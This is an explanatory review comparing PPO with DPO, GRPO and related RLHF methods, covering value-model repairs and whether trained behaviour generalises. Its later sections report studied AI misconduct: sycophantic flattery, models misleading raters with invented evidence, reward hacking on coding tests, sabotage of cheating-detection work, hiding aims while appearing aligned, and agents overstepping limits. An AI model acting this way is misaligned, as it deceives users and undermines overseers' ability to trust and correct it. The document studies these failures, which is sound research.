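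Much of the conflict with Xu and colleagues arises because the two papers use "DPO" for different methods. Spangher and colleagues used an online version, which collects new preferences during training, so their result doesn't show that DPO on a fixed dataset beats PPO. The closest method that Xu and colleagues tested was iterated DPO, which performed much closer to PPO than DPO on a fixed dataset did.

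Tuning explains some of the rest. Each algorithm got a sweep over three settings with three values each. For PPO these were the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is. The sweep left out batch size, advantage normalisation and the value model's starting weights, several of which had made a large difference in other teams' PPO runs. Giving every algorithm the same small sweep is a fair test of which one works best with little tuning, but not of how good PPO can be.

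Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO did worse because clipping, which limits each update, and the KL penalty together restricted the policy too much. But actor-critic, an older method that has a value model and no clipping, did about as badly in their experiments, which casts doubt on this explanation. A badly trained value model would explain both results. The PPO sweep did not vary the value model's settings, and the actor-critic sweep varied only whether the value model included the KL term.

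The models were also small, with 2 billion parameters each for the policies and the learned reward model. For summaries, the researchers also used a rule-based reward that combined word overlap with a length penalty. Some policies collapsed into repeating a fragment of a word, and Spangher and colleagues warn that this sometimes produced artificially high rewards. One summary they list as a good output begins "I'm a seventeen year old going into grade twelve, and idk where future going". In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, PPO's worst failures were also at the smallest model size.

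The judge also makes the ranking less certain. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%, so if its errors were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of the time. GRPO's 75% win rate could be luck, or GRPO may have learned a style that the judge happens to favour.

### Fresh samples without PPO

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind isolated one difference by training with the IPO loss both offline and online. The offline version used a fixed set of responses, while the online version used new responses from the current policy, ranked by a preference model. Neither version had a value model.

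Both versions overoptimised, but the online version reached a higher peak quality on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The researchers swept hyperparameters for the offline version and barely tuned the online one, so the results probably understate the advantage of fresh samples.

This is surprising because both versions learned from the same human comparisons. The online version had more responses but no new human judgements. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including that fresh samples are more varied, that the fixed dataset's responses are too poor, and that the preference model is better than the offline policy at telling good responses from bad. None accounted for the gap. The offline policy was better than the online one at picking the preferred response from a pair, but worse at writing one. Larger policies did not close the gap either.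 Offline training did improve when it used responses close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the first stage of online training.

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta went further by varying how often the model that generated the training responses received new weights. In the semi-online runs, it received them only once every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on user requests with a learned reward model, and separately on maths problems with a verifiable reward.

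| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Moving from offline to online DPO more than doubled the gain on AlpacaEval. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less, and each scored higher on one of the two chat benchmarks. Refreshing the generator every 10 updates achieved most of the gain on AlpacaEval and maths, and makes it possible to generate many responses in parallel. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference methods as a bridge between offline DPO and full reinforcement learning.

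Fresh samples may also reduce likelihood displacement. In the maths runs, the probability of the preferred responses did not fall much. But each pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one, so the difference between the responses may partly explain this. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment used the model's own responses, but sampled them only before training, and this did not prevent the damage.

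Online DPO also has stability problems. Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent sudden divergence, which they reduced by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps updates from becoming too large when gradients are tiny. Refreshing the generator only every 100 updates worked on maths but was too unstable with the learned reward. On maths, responses were more likely to shrink and performance to fall when the reference model was left fixed. With the learned reward, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. A team that switches from PPO to online DPO would still have to watch for most of the same warning signs.

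### How much of the lead is PPO's own

Iterated DPO gives a rough estimate of how much of PPO's advantage over DPO comes from fresh samples and a reward model, because it adds both to DPO but not clipping or a value model. On HH-RLHF, the average scores from a separate reward model were 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterated DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so iteration closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF, it closed the whole gap in safety but none of the gap in helpfulness.

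Programming seems to favour PPO more clearly. On introductory problems, tuned PPO improved Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter model by about 6 points, while iterated DPO made it about 4 points worse. But the DPO run sampled only five programs per problem, and when none passed the tests, it used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. On hard problems, the model was therefore learning partly from programs it hadn't written. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped maths problems with no correct attempt, and their online DPO clearly improved the model.

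Tuning also favoured PPO in the work by Xu and colleagues, who studied PPO's settings in detail but mainly varied the batch size for DPO. They did try three values of $\beta$ for DPO on dialogue, and its score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611, so a poor choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain why it scored lower than PPO there.

PPO's lead over offline DPO on dialogue and safety probably comes mostly from training on fresh samples scored by a reward model. Clipping and the value model add little and may make results worse. Xu and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO outperformed iterated DPO, but in the seventeen-algorithm benchmark, lightly tuned PPO did worse than online DPO. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Lanchantin and colleagues tested PPO with a value model, so their controlled experiments can't establish how much these components contribute.

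This weakens the case for PPO as a default, but it doesn't make offline DPO, the form that needs the least compute, a good replacement. Online DPO has to generate and score text throughout training, so it loses much of DPO's saving in compute. Offline DPO makes most sense when generating new samples takes a lot of compute. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train agents for long research tasks. The team had the SFT model attempt each task several times, then paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 training pairs. Those pairs at least started close to the policy, which should help, judging by Tang and colleagues' results. However, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that purely offline data can reinforce undesirable behaviour in the model that produced it.

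### Whether these benchmarks measure alignment

Most of these scores measure how highly a judge, usually another model, rates the responses. InstructGPT was aligned in a similarly limited sense, with the preferences of a particular group of labelers, but model judges are an imperfect substitute for people. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with human judges about 60% of the time. Given the proportions of wins, losses and ties, two judges choosing at random would have agreed about 35% of the time.

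Safety scores can mislead on their own. The PPO model that often refused to answer still gave safe responses 94.9% of the time, and the problem showed only in its helpfulness score of −8.04. A high chat score can also hide a loss elsewhere. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on user requests roughly tripled the model's AlpacaEval score but lowered its Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Interconnects reports that Ai2's PPO models scored highly on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

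PPO did worse than DPO on truthfulness in Ai2's tests, and truthfulness is closer to what most people mean by alignment than winning a comparison is. This may be because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong, but a reward model trained on human preferences may also reward answers that merely sound right. PPO probably produces models that people like better than those trained with offline DPO, but these results don't show that the models are more honest.

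## Whether a better value model makes PPO work on long responses

The comparisons with RLOO and DPO give little reason to keep the value model, but they mostly used short responses. A value model should help most on long responses, where giving every token the same advantage, as GRPO does, is least efficient. If a 5,000-token solution goes wrong at token 800, a good value model's prediction would drop there, so PPO could penalise the mistake itself. PPO gets this benefit only if someone can train a value model that accurate.

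Without fixes, PPO does far worse than GRPO on long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, ByteDance researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method on competition maths, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. On AIME, a hard US school maths competition, the PPO model got 5.6% of answers right and the GRPO model got 35.8%.

### How the value model's errors spread

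The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which wasn't trained to score unfinished answers. The ByteDance team found that the reward model tends to give less complete answers lower scores. The copied value model's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, even if the response isn't getting better, and PPO treats every rise as a sign that the response is going better than expected.

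Suppose the prediction rises by 0.01 with each token. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, these surprises give a token far from the end an advantage of about 0.20. The tenth token from the end gets only 0.08, because fewer surprises remain to be added up. If PPO then normalises the advantages, those of the last tokens become negative, so training discourages these tokens. The ByteDance team also saw higher advantages for earlier tokens. Their reward came from a program that checked the final answer and did not favour short responses, yet the responses shrank sharply. They concluded that the value model's bias had caused the collapse in length.

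The real reward could correct this bias, but very little of it reaches the early tokens. It enters the calculation only through the last surprise, which is the reward minus the final prediction. PPO multiplies that surprise by $0.95^n$ for a token $n$ steps before the end. In a 53-token answer, the limit for the summaries in Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the first token gets $0.95^{52}$, or about 7%. In a 1,000-token answer, it gets $0.95^{999}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-23}$, so its advantage depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions. The reward's weight usually decays in the same way in the value model's training targets, so the model learns its early predictions mostly from its later ones, including their errors.

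None of this would matter if the value model were accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a single token raises the true chance of success from 50% to 80%. An accurate model's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at that token, which gives the token its correct advantage of +0.3. The later surprises add up to +0.2 if the answer succeeds and −0.8 if it fails, so they average $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. Shrinking them therefore reduces noise without changing the token's average advantage.

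With $\lambda$ at 1, the value model doesn't need to be accurate. In the example, the token's advantage is then the final reward minus 0.5, which is +0.5 in the 80% of cases that succeed and −0.5 in the rest, so it again averages +0.3. This holds even if the value model still predicts 0.5 after the token. An error in the prediction before the token shifts the advantage of every token the policy could have written there by the same amount, so it favours none of them. But each estimate is either +0.5 or −0.5, so PPO needs many samples before the average of +0.3 becomes clear.

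### Training the value model before the policy

The ByteDance team's first fix was to pretrain the value model, a step that PPO-max also includes. A fixed SFT model writes responses, and the value model learns to predict their final rewards. The loss fell quickly at first, as the predictions reached the right range, and then slowly, as the value model learned which tokens helped. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The team suspects that 150 steps caused overfitting.

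The second repair was to train the value model with $\lambda = 1$, so that its targets are actual rewards, while keeping a lower $\lambda$ for the policy to limit noise. Together, the repairs raised PPO's accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The advantage didn't extend beyond maths. PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and they were almost equal on programming problems.

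Lowering the policy's $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 raised AIME accuracy from 29.4% to 41.9%. Accuracy was 41.3% at 0.95 and 34.3% at 0.9. When $\lambda$ is below 1, errors in the value model's predictions after each token can bias the policy's updates. The paper argues that a separately trained value model adds no bias, but its derivation removes only the prediction before each token. The results suggest that the pretrained value model was accurate enough for the reduction in noise to be worth some bias.

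A larger ByteDance team, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In either case the first token gets only about two billionths of the last surprise, even though both values are close to 1. Almost none of the reward reaches the early tokens directly, so VAPO relies on the value model having learned what those tokens are worth.

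The team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model and removed each change in turn.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value-model pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33% |
| VAPO with a fixed $\lambda$ for the policy | 45% |
| VAPO without one of its four other changes | 46% to 55% |
| DAPO, which has no value model | 50% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

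Removing the value model's pretraining brought back the collapse. VAPO peaked at 60% or 61% in all three repeated runs and never crashed, which is encouraging evidence that its results on long responses are repeatable. But the value model doesn't account for all of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and without that change it scored 54%, 4 points above DAPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 4 points is about one problem.

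### When a lambda of 1 is enough

A much simpler repair is to set $\lambda$ to 1 everywhere. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes large-scale reasoning training with plain PPO, using a $\lambda$ of 1, no discounting and the usual clip range of 0.2. According to Yue and colleagues, it performed about as well as GRPO and DAPO. PPO can therefore handle long responses once the decay is gone. But matching methods that have no value model does little to justify the extra compute needed to train one.

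Results differ on the best $\lambda$. The ByteDance team lost about 12 points by raising the policy's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1, while Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results at 1 on short dialogues. Batch size may explain some of the difference, because larger batches reduce noise but not bias.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied this trade-off in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The first, $c$, measures how closely its average update points in the right direction, with 1 being perfect. The second, $\nu$, measures how noisy its updates are. With $B$ responses per update, the expected match with the right direction is approximately

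$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 responses per update, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30. They score the same at 1,500 responses, and at 10,000 GRPO is ahead, 0.95 to 0.80. The formula closely matched measurements on simulated control tasks.

The language-model runs followed the same pattern. On maths, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, but GRPO tied with or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 and 4,096. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by running commands, over up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO led by up to 5.9 points on these tasks at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

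This is the best evidence that a value model is more useful on longer tasks, but it isn't conclusive. The command-line comparison had only one training run per setting, and the two tasks differed in much more than length. The value models also had the unusual advantage of seeing reference solutions or grading tests that the policy didn't see.

### What value models learn

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the value model with direct sampling. After each reasoning step, the policy finishes the answer nine times, and the average reward serves as the value at that point. A step's advantage is the change in this average from before the step to after it. This is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 0, the setting that depends most on accurate values, and it works because the sampled values are right on average. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two maths datasets with models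 of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers tuned PPO extensively and used the same settings for VinePPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain PPO's lower scores.

They also checked PPO's value model against near-exact values, which they got by finishing each partial answer 256 times. For most of training, the value model picked the best of five possible next steps only about as often as chance. Yet it scored well, between 0.7 and 0.9, on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for.

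A later experiment suggests how both results can be true. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, applied a trained value model to unfinished maths answers. After 256 tokens, differences between problems accounted for more than 99% of the variation in its scores, so the scores mostly reflected how hard the problem was. At that point, the model scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same problem 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. This rose to 60% after 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096.

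GRPO and RLOO adjust for a problem's difficulty by comparing several answers to it. A value model that has learned only difficulty can't identify the step that went wrong, but it lets PPO make the same adjustment without sampling several answers. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that value models help most when samples are scarce.

Value models may score near chance early in an answer because the outcome is still undecided. The five-step test is stronger evidence of a weakness in the value model, because VinePPO's nine samples identified the best step much more reliably than the value model did. Hwang and Kim found that the chance of solving a maths problem often settles well before the answer ends. If so, many important decisions come early, when value models have the least information.

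Estimating values by sampling also takes much more computation as responses get longer. If reasoning steps stay the same size, an answer ten times as long has ten times as many steps, and each continuation is about ten times as long, so sampling generates about a hundred times as much extra text. Kazemnejad and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so they showed that better value estimates help PPO but not that sampling them is practical for responses of 10,000 tokens.

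### Freezing the value model and using it as the reward

Li and colleagues instead expanded the value model's role. They trained it during an ordinary PPO run on maths, froze it, and then used it as both PPO's baseline and the reward. Its score on the last token estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. They corrected this score for length and converted it to a pass or fail, using 512 checked answers to set the threshold. After that, they could train without checking answers.

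After 300 steps, the model trained this way averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for standard PPO with answer checks. But the starting model already scored 40.0%, which left little room for a difference between the methods to show.

The same team argues that making several updates on each batch causes the instability that people blame on value models. Of their 29 runs with more than one update per batch, 23 became unstable, compared with 8 of 45 runs with a single update. All 25 single-update runs with batches of 1,024 responses were stable. The runs also differed in their starting models, rewards and length limits, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also saw GRPO collapse even with one update per batch. If the argument is right, it weakens the case against value models but doesn't support clipping, which has no effect when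 there is only one update.

### What the repairs cost

Training a 7-billion-parameter value model takes about 112 GB of memory for its weights and optimiser data, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues. At the same 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 512 GB.

| Repair | Memory | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and separate lambdas, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* | Full value model | About 100 extra steps to pretrain the value model |
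| *VAPO* | Full value model | 50 extra steps to pretrain the value model |
| $\lambda$ of 1, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Full value model | Same as standard PPO |
| Sampled values, *VinePPO* | No value model | Up to 2 times as long per step at 7 billion parameters and 5 times at 1.1 billion |
| Frozen value model, Li and colleagues | 9.4 GB less per GPU than PPO | 28% less time per step, after an 800-step PPO run on 563,200 checked answers |

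In these experiments, VinePPO's steps were slower than PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one. The frozen value model's savings exclude the long run needed to train it, so using one makes most sense for a team that already has a good value model or plans to reuse one many times.

Whether a conventional value model is worth its extra compute depends on the number of responses per update. On the command-line tasks, Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, the two methods performed equally well, but GRPO needed 18% to 29% less compute.

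### What carries over to human preferences

All of these repairs were developed on tasks where a program can check the result, but some should still work in RLHF. The bias from starting the value model as a copy of the reward model arises there too, and pretraining the value model needs no new human labels, because the reward model can score as many sampled responses as the team wants. Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments used a learned reward, so they provide some direct support for a $\lambda$ of 1 in RLHF, though only on short responses.

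Other parts depend on having a correct answer. Wei and colleagues showed the value model a reference solution, and *VAPO* trained the policy to imitate verified answers, but a request for advice has neither. RLHF may also need a value model less than maths does. GRPO gets no training signal when every answer to a hard maths problem fails. In RLHF, a learned reward model almost always gives the answers different scores, so GRPO still gets a signal, although some of those differences will be errors.

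The bigger concern is that a value model in RLHF learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. If the reward model overrates confident claims, an accurate value model will lead PPO to assign a high advantage to the words that make an answer sound confident. Better credit assignment would then help PPO exploit the error faster.

The frozen value model provides the closest test of this on long responses because it is a learned reward, although it was trained on checked answers rather than human preferences. When Li and colleagues used its length-corrected score directly, without the pass-or-fail threshold, accuracy on AIME 2026 peaked at 29.2%, above standard PPO's best of 25.0%. Accuracy then fell below standard PPO's as the policy exploited the score's remaining length bias. With the uncorrected score, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The score was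 unsafe to maximise even though the value model could still be used to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones well in most of these runs.

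## Whether behaviour trained by RLHF holds outside the training setting

Most comparisons of PPO with other methods test the finished model on prompts much like the ones it trained on. Users then use the model in different situations, such as asking it questions whose answers they can't check or leaving it to work unsupervised on a computer. The model may behave badly in these situations even if the PPO run was stable, stopped before overoptimisation did much harm, and produced answers that raters liked.

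The objective itself leaves this open, because it is an average over the training prompts $D$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

A prompt that never appears in $D$ adds nothing to this average, so every way of answering it is equally optimal, and even perfect optimisation would not determine which one the model learns. That depends on how training on other prompts changed the model's weights.

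Models trained with different optimisers could generalise differently. In the RLOO runs by Çağatan and colleagues, replacing clipping with a gentler penalty preserved much more of the model's ability to follow precise instructions. It is therefore worth asking whether another algorithm would have prevented each failure.

### Where the training carried over

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, and it improved on GPT-3 in more than preference comparisons. When the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

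InstructGPT's toxicity depended on its instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when they asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be toxic. InstructGPT also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

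Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also used PPO in 2022 to train models of up to 52 billion parameters, using comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their small models got worse at standard language tests, but the two largest mostly held steady or improved. This is encouraging about side effects, although the tests measure ability rather than conduct.

Recent models give stronger evidence that alignment training changes what a model does when it acts on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated tasks from the company's coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also built a test from a real incident involving Hugging Face. In the test, a model faces a hard or impossible task and can overstep its limits to finish it. Without safeguards,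 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

These results don't show which part of the training produced the gain. OpenAI doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it lists improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. Much of the gain could therefore come from pretraining, before any RLHF.

### Sycophancy and the comparisons behind it

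In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions, then asked for the model's own view. On questions about philosophy and language research, the 52-billion-parameter models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's RLHF did not remove the sycophancy, and the reward models tended to score agreement with the user highly.

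*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants from three companies and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user questioned its answer and asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" then looked for the cause of sycophancy in about 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's human comparisons. It labelled each response for features such as being truthful, relevant or well written, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that people would prefer the response. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, so the people comparing responses rewarded some flattery even though they weren't asking for it.

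A slight preference for agreeable answers in the training comparisons can produce a policy that strongly favours them. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer over an equally good one 53% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. If the reference model writes both equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.05, the optimal policy writes the agreeable one $e^{0.12/0.05} \approx 11$ times as often as the other, or about 92% of the time. A coefficient of 0.2 lowers the share to 65%, but the stronger penalty also limits every improvement the team wanted.

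DPO has the same ideal policy as PPO, so it creates the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues also found that changing the reward reduced sycophancy when the optimiser stayed the same. In best-of-n sampling, choosing responses with the Claude 2 reward model gave more sycophantic answers than choosing them with a version of that model prompted to favour truthful responses.

Sycophancy comes only partly from reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage. Pretraining text contains many examples of people agreeing with one another, and supervised training examples may add more.

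### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognised this behaviour as a safety concern for users with mental health problems or a heavy emotional reliance on the model.

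The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI still considered the buttons useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Adding a useful signal to a reward can make the combined reward worse. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main reward gets 60% of the weight and user approval 40%, the flattering answer scores higher overall, at 0.78 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

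Several checks might have caught the model's sycophancy before launch. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, the offline evaluations found nothing wrong, and OpenAI had told testers to look at tone and style without mentioning sycophancy. Some testers still thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups.

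The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because they measured whether people liked the responses in the short term, and the new reward had trained the model on nearly the same thing. A model with the fault would therefore do well on them. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but the decision went against it.

OpenAI describes this stage of GPT-4o's training as reinforcement learning on several reward signals, without naming the algorithm. PPO, GRPO and RLOO would all have received the same combined score. A weaker optimiser might have produced a milder form of the same sycophancy, which perhaps would have escaped notice for longer. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it planned to fix the problem by changing how it collects feedback and giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

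### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Flattery is visible to someone looking for it, but Wen and colleagues studied a less visible failure in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used PPO to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and the researchers compared those judgements with the true answers.

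"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports that RLHF made models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programs. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in that share adds 12 points to its overall approval, even though its answers are no better.

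On the reading questions, the model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming tasks, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the tests people tended to try but failed others. Wen and colleagues had not asked for deception, and a detection method that had worked on models deliberately trained to mislead did not work on these.

The finding may not extend to raters with more time or to models much larger than the ones tested, which had around 7 billion parameters. An expert with an afternoon would have caught more of the errors. But raters in commercial RLHF programmes are also short of time, and what models write has become harder for a person to check in ten minutes since 2024.

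This failure is only loosely tied to PPO, although PPO was the optimiser here and critics can cite the failure against it. If a persuasive wrong answer gets more approval than a clumsy right one, any method that maximises approval will favour the wrong answer, including DPO trained on the same judgements. For programs, the remedy is to replace the quick judgement with a fuller set of tests, but checking answers to the reading questions requires someone to read the passage.

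### Bias that preference training barely moved

The evidence on bias includes a direct comparison of algorithms. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, asked whether training a model to be helpful and harmless changes its attitude to speakers of African American English. They took tweets in that dialect, paired them with versions of the same meaning in Standard American English, and measured how likely the model was to describe each speaker with a given trait. For a trait $t$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the association score is

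$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)},$$

where $x_i$ is the African American English text and $y_i$ its standard version. A trait that is always twice as likely after the first gets a score of 0.69, and a model that treated the speakers alike would score 0 on every trait. The researchers call this covert bias because the prompt never mentions race. For overt bias, they replaced the tweets with explicit racial labels.

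Before preference training, Llama 3 8B associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with the standard dialect. This pattern remained after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons with RLOO, DPO or ORPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). Overt associations changed more, so a test that named race would have been more reassuring than one that didn't.

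Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the covert associations harder to shift. The average score moved by 0.175 without it, a change of about 19% in the ratio of probabilities, and by 0.053, or about 5%, with it. Barnhart and colleagues say that supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" biases. A bigger change isn't necessarily an improvement, since scores can also move away from 0, and the overall pattern stayed much the same with or without fine-tuning.

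More varied data didn't help much. The old pattern persisted after training on 74,806 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. Training for three passes over the original comparisons also made little difference.

The pattern persisted under RLOO, DPO and ORPO, so the choice of optimiser seems to matter little here, although none of these runs used PPO. The closest case is Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta trained with a mixture of methods that included both PPO and DPO, so we cannot tell what PPO contributed to its results. Its curve was perhaps the flattest in the study, but nearly all the traits had shifted towards the standard dialect, which Barnhart and colleagues regard as a new bias.

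The study is weaker evidence against RLHF than its title suggests. The comparisons covered helpfulness and harmlessness in general, and contained little that would reward a model for treating two dialects alike. The team also trained only small add-on modules instead of all the weights, with settings they admit may not be the best. They showed that training the model to be harmless in general did not make it treat the dialects fairly, which is roughly what we would expect from the objective for prompts outside $D$.

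### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour in agentic tasks

Safety researchers worry most about the gap between conversation and agentic work, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an experiment on this gap.

Researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that means success, so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where these tricks worked. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

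The model's behaviour also got worse in ways unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of the time it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

The researchers next applied ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in tests that looked like chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, so testing it only in conversations would have missed the misalignment.

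The original misalignment here came from reinforcement learning against tests the model could cheat, with a reward closer to the verifiable kind, and not from RLHF. RLHF fell short as a repair because it corrected the model's behaviour only on prompts roughly like those used in RLHF training.

As one remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, on more than 99% of attempts, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. They attribute the drop to the model no longer learning to connect cheating with being the sort of system that does harmful things. A few words in the prompt changed how the behaviour generalised while the training algorithm stayed the same, so the algorithm seems unlikely to be the main cause of the wider misalignment. Nobody has repeated the experiment with several algorithms,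 though, and some might lead to less misalignment elsewhere.

### Repairing RLHF without replacing it

Defenders of RLHF can answer that these are mostly faults in what developers chose to train on. On this view, developers could add agentic prompts if chat prompts produce good behaviour only in chat, help raters spot errors they would otherwise miss, and write down what raters should reward instead of flattery.

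MacDiarmid and colleagues found that adding more diverse prompts to safety training, including some beyond chat, removed much of the misalignment that chat prompts had left. This is the most direct answer to their own negative result, since it kept RLHF and changed the prompt distribution $D$. However, the developer must anticipate the right kinds of situation, and an agent can do far more things than anyone will think to include.

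In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human labels for harmlessness with the choices of a model, which compared pairs of responses according to a short list of written principles. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless at a given level of helpfulness, and the models were less likely to dodge difficult questions. The steps after labelling, including reinforcement learning, were essentially the same as in Anthropic's earlier RLHF, so the improvement came from the feedback.

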